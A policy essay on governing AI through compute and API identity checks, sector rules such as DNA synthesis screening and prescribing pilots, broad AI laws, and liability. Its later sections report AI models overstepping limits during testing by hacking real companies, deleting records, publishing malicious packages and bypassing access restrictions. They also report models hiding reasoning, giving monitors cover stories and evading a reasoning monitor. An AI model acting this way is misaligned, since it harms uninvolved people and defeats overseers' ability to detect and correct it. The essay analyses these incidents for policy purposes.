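### Checking who rents the chips

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting time on them. They wanted the government to make cloud providers identify any customer who used roughly as much computation as training GPT-4, then one of the leading models, had taken.

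The provider would verify the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. To monitor usage, the provider would count chip-hours, as it already does for billing, without reading the customer's data. It would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company on a sanctions list, one with unexplained funding, or one that wanted far more computation than the leading models need.

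Egan and Heim preferred identity checks to banning Chinese customers. Unlike a chip exporter, a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to computing power at any time. A ban would also encourage Chinese companies to develop their own supply or rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim foresaw that some customers would split a large training run into pieces below the threshold, perhaps using a different provider for each. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but American antitrust law may restrict that.

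Egan and Heim also thought the checks could help stop an AI model from renting servers to copy itself, because the provider would find no legitimate legal entity behind the account. A capable model might get around this with false identities, as the resellers did.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), issued in January, would reach much smaller customers. It would make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify every foreign customer, however little computing power the customer rented. Before opening an account, they would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The rule would also require reports on foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

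The department took comments on the rule until the end of April 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), but appears never to have made it final. The part on AI training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has been rescinded. But the identity checks came from a January 2021 order, at the end of President Trump's first term, so the department could probably still finish that part.

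Under current rules, a company that rents out chips is generally not exporting them, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore rent chips abroad that it is not allowed to buy. Congress's proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence when foreigners use controlled technology remotely in ways that could seriously threaten national security. The Act would not directly require KYC checks, but a provider that has to refuse certain foreigners must find out who its customers are. The department would still have to decide which chips and customers need a licence.

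The House passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March the bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee. In July it was not among the three chip bills that senators were adding to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

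Its main idea may become law anyway. In early December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the chip bills to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bills now include remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version of the Act. According to *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026), Banks said on 5 December that McCormick's measure was already in the Senate's bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

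American officials will find it harder to supervise providers abroad than at home. At a hearing on 3 December, Scott complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia now requires certain cloud companies outside the United States to run software that tracks its chips, according to the analyst Nick Patience. Tracking can reveal that a chip has moved, but it does not identify the person renting it. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, where no American company can check who uses them.

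### What six months buys

Open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by roughly half a year. Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. Suppose also that a thousand criminals want to use it, and identity checks on the closed model keep out 800 of them. Those 800 wait six months, so the checks prevent 4,800 months of criminal use. That is a fifth of the 24,000 months of use the thousand criminals could have had over two years, and 8% of what they could have had over five.

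Distillation reduces how much criminal use the checks prevent. If the open model would have taken nine months without the stolen answers, keeping the laboratories out would raise the prevented use from 4,800 months to 7,200. Catching all 200 remaining criminals while the laboratories still got through would raise it only to 6,000. Nobody has measured the three-month speedup assumed here, but if the true figure is close to that, AI companies should put more effort into finding laboratories than into finding individual criminals.

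Preventing a fifth of the use may prevent much more than a fifth of the harm from hacking, if defenders use the six months as Toner's adaptation buffer. Six months is too short in biology, because testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. Checks on who buys synthetic DNA look more useful there, since they work whichever model the buyer used. Checks on closed models don't help with anything that open models can already do.

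The six-month delay restarts with each new ability, so criminals who depend on open models would stay about six months behind for as long as the lag lasts. The delay is useful, but it covers only the newest abilities.

After July, the cloud company is the only business that could check an attacker's identity, and a check designed for training runs will miss most attackers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. GLM-5.3 could turn a Firefox security fix into a working attack for about $1,000, or 50,000 times less. A customer spending that much looks like any small business. The 2024 proposal would have identified such customers only if they were foreign, and no cloud company could check an attacker who owned a suitable computer.

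Ten thousand attacks at $1,000 each would cost $10 million. A cloud provider should notice an attacker spending that much, unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts. Egan and Heim deliberately left the computation used to run models out of their scheme, but once people can download a model, that computation is what a cloud provider can still control.

Checks on training can help earlier, by slowing the laboratories that produce the open models. If losing rented chips delayed these laboratories by another two months, the 800 criminals in the example would wait eight months instead of six. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the same checks would slow this kind of copying.

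But this threshold would go out of date like the others. On Ball's estimate of falling costs, a $50 million training run would cost $500,000 two years later. Many ordinary cloud customers spend that much, so the scheme would either miss the run or burden thousands of harmless businesses.

### The record of bank checks

Banks have been checking customers for decades. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide to comply with financial crime rules in 2022.

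Banks report more when regulators punish them for not reporting. From 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply. Customers adapted by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 a day that triggered a report, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Criminals have also hidden behind shell companies. The laboratories that spread their requests over thousands of Claude accounts used similar tactics.

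More reports do not necessarily mean less crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze only about 0.2% of the money that criminals laundered. That figure understates what the checks achieve, because it doesn't count the criminals they deter or the costs they impose on the rest. Still, it gives little reason to expect identity checks to keep determined people away from AI.

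The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). In the early years of bank reporting, when the law required reports but nobody enforced it, most banks did not report. Cloud companies may do even less if reporting is optional.

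Banks also have advantages that AI companies lack. Catching only some money launderers is worthwhile because missing one does not help the others. The same is true of criminals who use an AI model, but if the company misses a laboratory that publishes a copy of the model, everyone else can use it too. Banks also operate under common international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 and which publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Cloud computing has no comparable system, so a customer turned away by a provider in Virginia can try one in Malaysia.

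### Privacy and the defenders' queue

The 2024 proposal would exempt Americans, but providers would have to make reasonable efforts to verify customers' claims to be American. In practice, many Americans would have to prove who they were to qualify. This would be a small burden for a company that has already given its bank the same documents, and a larger one for a student renting a server for an afternoon.

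Identity checks can pose a greater privacy risk for API customers than for bank or cloud customers. A bank knows a customer's name and payments, but an AI company that verifies identities could link a person's legal name to the questions they ask, including questions about their health or their employer. A hacker or a court order could then expose both. Some cloud companies have less to expose because they sell "confidential" computing, which prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to judge customers by how many chip-hours they use and how they connect their chips, which often reveals whether they are training a model. That protects privacy but makes a customer's stated purpose difficult to verify.

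Identity checks hurt defenders mostly by delaying them. In the earlier example, a hospital that waits two months for approval has four months left before attackers can download an equivalent model. A hospital that waits seven months would do better to download the open model. Small organisations will probably wait longest, since few have staff to handle the application or a reputation that gets them approved early. Volunteers who maintain widely used software under pseudonyms may never apply.

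OpenAI has offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which lowers their costs but doesn't shorten the wait. After the fraud, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited those routes most. Honest students and researchers who use these routes now face stricter checks too, while anyone can download GLM-5.3 without giving a name.

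## Do sector rules work whoever built the model?

Hospitals, banks and power companies need official permission to operate, so their regulators know who they are and where to find them. A hospital that switches to another AI model still has the same inspectors and can still lose its licence.

### Licensed work

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision. The rule also covers decisions made with a model, so a bank that can't give the reasons for such a rejection breaks the law whether it trained the model, bought it or downloaded it. Banks therefore have an incentive to avoid models they can't explain.

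Power companies are in a similar position. After a blackout in 2003 left about 50 million people without electricity, Congress made reliability standards compulsory, with penalties that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Under those standards, a company that lets an AI agent operate its control systems still has to decide who and what gets access to them, even though nobody wrote the standards with AI agents in mind.

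Hiring is harder to police. Employers don't need a licence to hire, so no inspector visits, and enforcement depends mostly on complaints. Discrimination law applies whatever software the employer uses, but rejected applicants seldom learn that software rejected them.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A sector rule can also keep out AI that would help people. Prescribing law generally requires a licensed human, so a state that wants AI to prescribe has to decide when to relax the rule. Utah is testing one way to do this. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state let Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, at prices from $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews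 the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

The short list of drugs probably does more for safety than the reviews. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 patients include no such mistake, and the physician would then relax the checks without having seen one. That is tolerable when a mistake usually causes irritated skin, but it would not be for blood thinners. A state that extended the scheme to riskier drugs would need far more reviewed cases at each stage.

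The state deals with Nolla, so the arrangement would work just as well if Nolla had built its product on downloaded weights. Its weak point is a change of model. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would provide little evidence about the new one, so a state copying the scheme should send the company back to the first stage whenever it changes models.

A patient can ask a model at home about acne and get much the same advice. But the law controls the physical product, so a pharmacist will not hand over the medicine without a valid prescription.

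### Who checks orders for DNA

Somebody trying to make a dangerous virus also needs supplies. The genetic sequences of many viruses are public, but turning a sequence into physical material usually means ordering synthetic DNA from a specialist company. Screening requires these companies to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. The checks are the same whichever AI model advised the customer, and even if none did.

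*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports a comparison of more than 200 places where governments could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA looked the most promising. A supplier can tell a lot about a buyer's intentions from an order for part of the smallpox genome, but almost nothing from an order for pipettes. The market is also fairly concentrated. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

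Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a poliovirus from chemicals and private companies started looking for ways to prevent misuse. The government first issued guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that framework within 90 days.

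The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, through screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA on the spot, must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

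The penalties could worry a university. It can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years for a violation, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution.

Privately funded laboratories face no such duty. They do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may well screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises a report in *Science* in which biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out that it does not cover the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time.

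Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover the private market. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two early in the next Congress. Large American suppliers support such a law, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Europe's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and predicts its adoption in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen.

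American rules can still reach some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30% to 40% of the world market, and a supplier that wants their business has to meet their conditions. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### What tests of screening found

In the best-known test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posing as an organisation with no laboratory, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. The researchers had lightly disguised the orders, and each supplier saw only its own. The test reflects practice in October 2023, and critics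 disputed its methods, but IFP writes that later unpublished studies, done with industry and government, confirmed that screening was inadequate.

The software has improved since. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs that their makers had recently updated to recognise dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. Two were reliable, and the other two did better after further upgrades. But many suppliers may not use such software. Zakaria and colleagues found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide. That count probably understates how much DNA gets screened, because the largest firms tend to belong to the consortium, and some small firms may screen without advertising it. An older estimate put the consortium members' share of world production at about 80%.

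IFP's target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and for 90% of them to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both hold, an order sent to a supplier chosen at random has about a 72% chance of being caught. If the buyer can find out which suppliers don't screen, the chance falls to nearly zero. IFP therefore wants to keep buyers from knowing which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it because thieves could not tell which cars did.

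The new American policy works against this. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary for research institutions, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Universities need the list to know where they may buy, but anyone else can read it and will reasonably suspect that the companies missing from it don't screen. A law requiring every supplier in the country to screen, whether listed or not, would remove most of this problem.

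Screening may also get less useful as biology advances. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn that new laboratory methods mean it is no longer enough to check only long, gene-length orders, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless suppliers update them. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening and so has a stake in its success. They remain optimistic, but say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if screening stopped being worth it.

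### Laws that cover every important decision

Prescribing rules and DNA screening each cover one activity. Lawmakers have also tried to cover all the important decisions AI might influence with a single law, but these laws have faced much more difficulty.

Texas's HB 1709 shows one reason. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments, which sound reasonable for software that rejects loan applications. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the bill defined a decision so broadly that it included the small choices leading up to the final one.

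So a business might have needed both documents before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. If a manager used a chatbot to help write the job description, and the result differed from what the manager would have written alone, the business might have needed them for the chatbot too. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that judges might reject this reading of the bill, but a cautious company would not want to rely on that.

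Their example is flawed because it involves a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted companies that count as small under federal standards. Larger employers, which can better afford lawyers, would have faced the problem. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to push decisions about AI up to senior managers, whereas new technology usually spreads fastest when ordinary staff can experiment with it. Texas dropped the approach and in June 2025 enacted a narrower law, which mainly forbids companies to use AI with the intention of causing certain harms.

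Colorado did enact a broad law in 2024 but has never enforced it. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and on 14 May the state repealed it and passed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The original required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and to write impact assessments. The replacement drops the assessments and focuses on the person affected. A bank, for example, will have to disclose that it used AI, show a rejected applicant the data the AI relied on, and let the applicant correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The replacement is uncertain too. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended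 because of xAI's suit while the attorney general worked on detailed rules.

A narrower Colorado law on AI in health care took effect in August without such trouble, according to *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday* (Wilson, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious version of these rules. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and requires risk management, good training data, records, human oversight and security for each. The Act deals well with diffusion. A company that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use the developer did not intend takes on the full duties of a provider, and the exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones. The Act also partly addresses Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about insurers, since software that only does a narrow clerical task, such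 as reading a scanned form, can avoid the high-risk label.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for most listed uses and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Nobody has yet been fined for breaking the high-risk rules, so their effect on safety is unknown.

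Since July 2023, a law of this kind in New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that substantially helps them choose whom to hire, and to publish the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 18 had posted an audit. Since each employer judges for itself whether its software is covered, nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors had found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

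The estimated cost of complying depends on what a company already does. In 2021 the European Commission expected the high-risk duties to add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average €170,000 system, plus a few thousand more for checking. But researchers working for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system, which the Act also requires, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, while a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications probably doesn't. This is a good argument for adding AI duties to existing sector rules where a sector has them.

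### Careful users and criminals

HB 1709 and the first Colorado law were meant to stop respectable employers and lenders from treating people unfairly, which only they can do at scale. A common objection to use-based laws is that honest companies fill in the forms and criminals ignore them. That is true of these two laws, but they were never meant to stop criminals. A fairer criticism is that the paperwork may not reduce discrimination enough to justify its cost, and the New York record gives this some support.

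Use-based rules are easier to defend where criminals have to buy something. A DNA supplier can refuse an order whether or not the customer intends to obey the law. Nearly all its customers are honest, so they bear most of the inconvenience, but the burden on each is small. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with the help of AI, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. It also cites a British analysis that estimated £3.50 of benefit to society for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. The British estimate depends on guesses about how often pandemics happen and how many of them screening would prevent.

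Fraud has a similar choke point, because a swindler with a downloaded model still needs a bank to move the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into sending a payment. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so a bank loses money when it lets a swindler open an account, however the swindler wrote the messages.

Buyers can evade these controls by finding a supplier in a country without rules or by using an older benchtop machine. But a careless DNA supplier ships to one customer at a time, and police may be able to trace the order afterwards, so partial coverage helps much more with DNA than with models.

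Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier once the attacker has the model and a suitable computer. Governments can still require likely victims, such as hospitals and power companies, to repair known flaws quickly and keep backups. A large power company can hire the staff to comply, but a fine for noncompliance would leave a small water utility with even less money for repairs.

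## Which catastrophic and misalignment risks do these demands miss?

Sector rules put duties on businesses such as hospitals, banks and DNA suppliers. Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved no such business, because they happened while AI companies were testing their own models. Training and testing are one of five routes by which AI could cause severe harm. The others are a company's internal use of its models, misaligned behaviour that users cannot detect, the use of a downloaded model to kill large numbers of people, and harm so great that nobody could pay for it. The routes overlap, since an accident in testing could also cause harm too great to compensate, but the demands work differently on each.

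| Route to harm | Use-based rules and identity checks | Liability and insurance | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or testing | Almost nothing | Strong, if someone can trace the harm | Can require safeguards in advance |
| Internal deployment | Very little | Weak until outsiders suffer harm | Can restrict the largest developers |
| Behaviour users cannot detect | Can limit the damage | Moderate, once harm comes to light | Can require tests before release |
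| Mass killing with an open-weight model | DNA screening helps | Very weak | Can delay it |
| Harm nobody can pay for | Only DNA screening and similar controls | Only through near misses | Can act before the harm |

The last column holds only for developers that the law covers, and they make up a smaller share of the total as abilities spread.

### Harm during testing

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The company was testing the models' hacking skills, without their usual safeguards, by asking them to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.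 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database.

Anthropic had no customer in these tests, so a rule on deployers would have applied to nobody. Hacking laws apply to everyone, but they usually depend on a person's intent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, lawyers writing on Mondaq pointed out that the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Ryan Calo, who co-directs the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case would succeed, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless.

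Negligence fits better. OpenAI chose to run models with offensive skills, without their safety filters, in an environment that failed to contain them, and the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test. The Mondaq lawyers think this begins to look like a lack of reasonable care. Calo adds that such accidents should be easier to prove foreseeable now that they have started to happen. The biggest developers can also easily pay for harm on this scale.

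A successful lawsuit would probably make companies contain their tests better. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as it intended, which is a cheap precaution. The lawsuit might do less to change the models themselves. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue the task.

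Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added evidence that the systems were real. The model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test with a similar flaw, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. A company that isolated its tests perfectly would avoid these lawsuits, even under strict liability, but could still sell a model with that tendency. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is instructing the model to attack anything.

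Victims also have to find out who attacked them. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days and still could not tell which model was responsible, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. OpenAI confirmed which one it was. One of Anthropic's own incidents happened in January but came to light only in August, because the company's first search of about 141,000 test records missed it. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

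Strict liability does not help a victim who never learns that an AI company was involved, but a duty to report incidents would. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face case shows the need for stronger requirements to share information.

The organisation testing a model is sometimes not its developer. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A victim could blame AISI for connecting the model to the internet or Anthropic for how it trained the model, and each could blame the other. A licence for developers would not have covered AISI's choice.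 AISI has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in these tests, and Anthropic now sets conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

### Small incidents and lawsuits

Weil's punitive damages depend on smaller accidents reaching court before a disaster. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of AI agents misbehaving, but few seem to have reached a court.

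Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI after the break-in. The suit Lotz describes came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group. LASST argues that responding to the incident disrupted its work and diverted its resources. It is asking for an injunction, a court order to stop certain conduct, so even a complete victory would not produce the kind of award Weil has in mind.

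Unlike damages, an injunction would directly govern OpenAI's future conduct. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes it would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. But part of the order would only bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, which is already illegal, and OpenAI could answer that nobody there knew about the access. The company says the suit is completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. If the court agreed, it would be imposing a capability limit on a single company.

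Other incidents give people even less to sue over. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, so a court would have little to compensate. The pressure to change came from politicians instead. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the report prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, and Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing.

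Even an obvious victim may not sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The person removed has a fair complaint, but hiring a lawyer would cost far more than the class.

This matters for Weil's scheme because the award has to grow as the chance of a successful lawsuit shrinks, possibly to more than the company owns.

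The ARCH Act's strict liability would cover accidents in training and testing, but only catastrophic ones, and none of the incidents that Anthropic has described came close to that level of harm. People harmed by smaller accidents would still have to prove carelessness. If legislators want the law to cover near misses, they should apply strict liability to much smaller harms when a model breaks into systems on its own. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues for using existing tort law to do this, by treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous.

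### Models that stay inside the company

If a company never releases a model, that model has no customers whose identity the company could check or who could sue it. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some insiders say the companies should stop training new models.

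Keeping a model inside the company has a large benefit. Criminals cannot use it and rival laboratories cannot train on its answers, so its abilities probably spread more slowly. But the danger then moves inside the company, where lawsuits, insurance and use-based rules have the least effect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a misaligned model to create its next models, update existing ones or monitor its own security. The model might pass its faults on to its successors or fail to report a breach, and for a long time nobody outside the company would suffer any harm. Until somebody did, there would be no grounds for a lawsuit. An insurer that pays only for claims would have little reason to look for a fault that could take years to lead to a claim.

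Legislators could try to write a use-based rule for this situation. LASST's complaint calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer" of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a law on deployers could also cover a company that uses its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that use-based rules could address some of the risk if a developer used its model to trade for profit on financial markets, where similar rules could apply to other traders. Building the next AI model is not regulated in the same way. A law could regulate it, but only a few companies build frontier models, so the result would be close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate those companies directly.

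Reviewing models before release does not help if a company never plans to release them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) criticises the American government's focus on deployment for this reason. It also warns that the government's June ban on Mythos could discourage companies from disclosing dangers. If a company found dangerous biological abilities in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell the government unless a law required it, and officials would lose time to prepare.

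The best reply from supporters of liability is that insurers can act early. Trout and colleagues argue that regulation tends to arrive too early or too late for a new technology, whereas "it's never too early for insurers to start pricing in risk". Long before any release or accident, an insurer could ask a developer how it isolates its tests, which systems its models can change and who reads the logs, and make good answers a condition of coverage.

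Inspectors can verify such precautions fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not detect misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed, and an outside insurer would usually know less about the model than Anthropic did. Insurance could therefore make companies contain their models better without revealing which models most need containing.

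### Behaviour that users cannot detect

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to use-based rules is that a model acquires its dangerous tendencies in training, and the people who use it can rarely see them. For example, if a bank uses an AI agent that learned in training to hide flaws in its work, the bank could follow every rule on testing and record-keeping and still install faulty payment software written by the agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that deception and misalignment are "not suited, by their nature, to be addressed at point of use".

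The bank can still limit the damage, although they are right that it cannot find or remove the tendency. A bank does not know which employees are dishonest, so it does not let any of them move a large sum alone. It can likewise restrict which systems an AI agent may change and require a second approval for important changes. Its regulator can require this regardless of who built the model.

Such controls are weaker if the second approver is also an AI system. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

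Asking the model is not a reliable check either. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a cover story. A hospital or a bank can't be expected to do better at this than an AI company's own researchers.

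Developer liability suits this route better than deployer liability because only the developer can remove the tendency, but this liability works only after someone discovers the behaviour.

### Mass killing with a downloaded model

Most of these demands would not stop a terrorist who uses a downloaded model to help make a pathogen. The threat of damages would do little to deter them, and identity checks on closed models don't apply. The main exception is DNA screening, since the terrorist still needs the DNA.

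Leicht and Phillips-Robins explain that open-weight models are also harder to review before release. Officials can count a closed model's safeguards in its favour, but they would have to decide whether an open-weight model is acceptable without safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that this could set a prohibitively high standard. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, so that the government doesn't automatically respond with a ban when one of these models alarms it. A developer whose model failed could still sell access to it through its own servers.

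Defenders against hacking who had early access to Mythos may have needed only a few weeks to repair important software. Defences against a pathogen take much longer, so a delay in releasing dangerous biological abilities is more useful than a delay in releasing hacking abilities, provided governments use the time. For example, the American policy on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027, ten months from now. If a developer held back a model with expert virology skills for a year, the screening would start before the release, although private buyers would still be exempt unless Congress acts.

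### Harm that nobody can pay for

Damages deter too weakly even for disasters far too small to kill millions of people. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the attacks of September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including about $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest came from frightened people changing how they spent and travelled. Courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so even a defendant able to pay for every death and all the property damage would have paid only about 37% of the cost.

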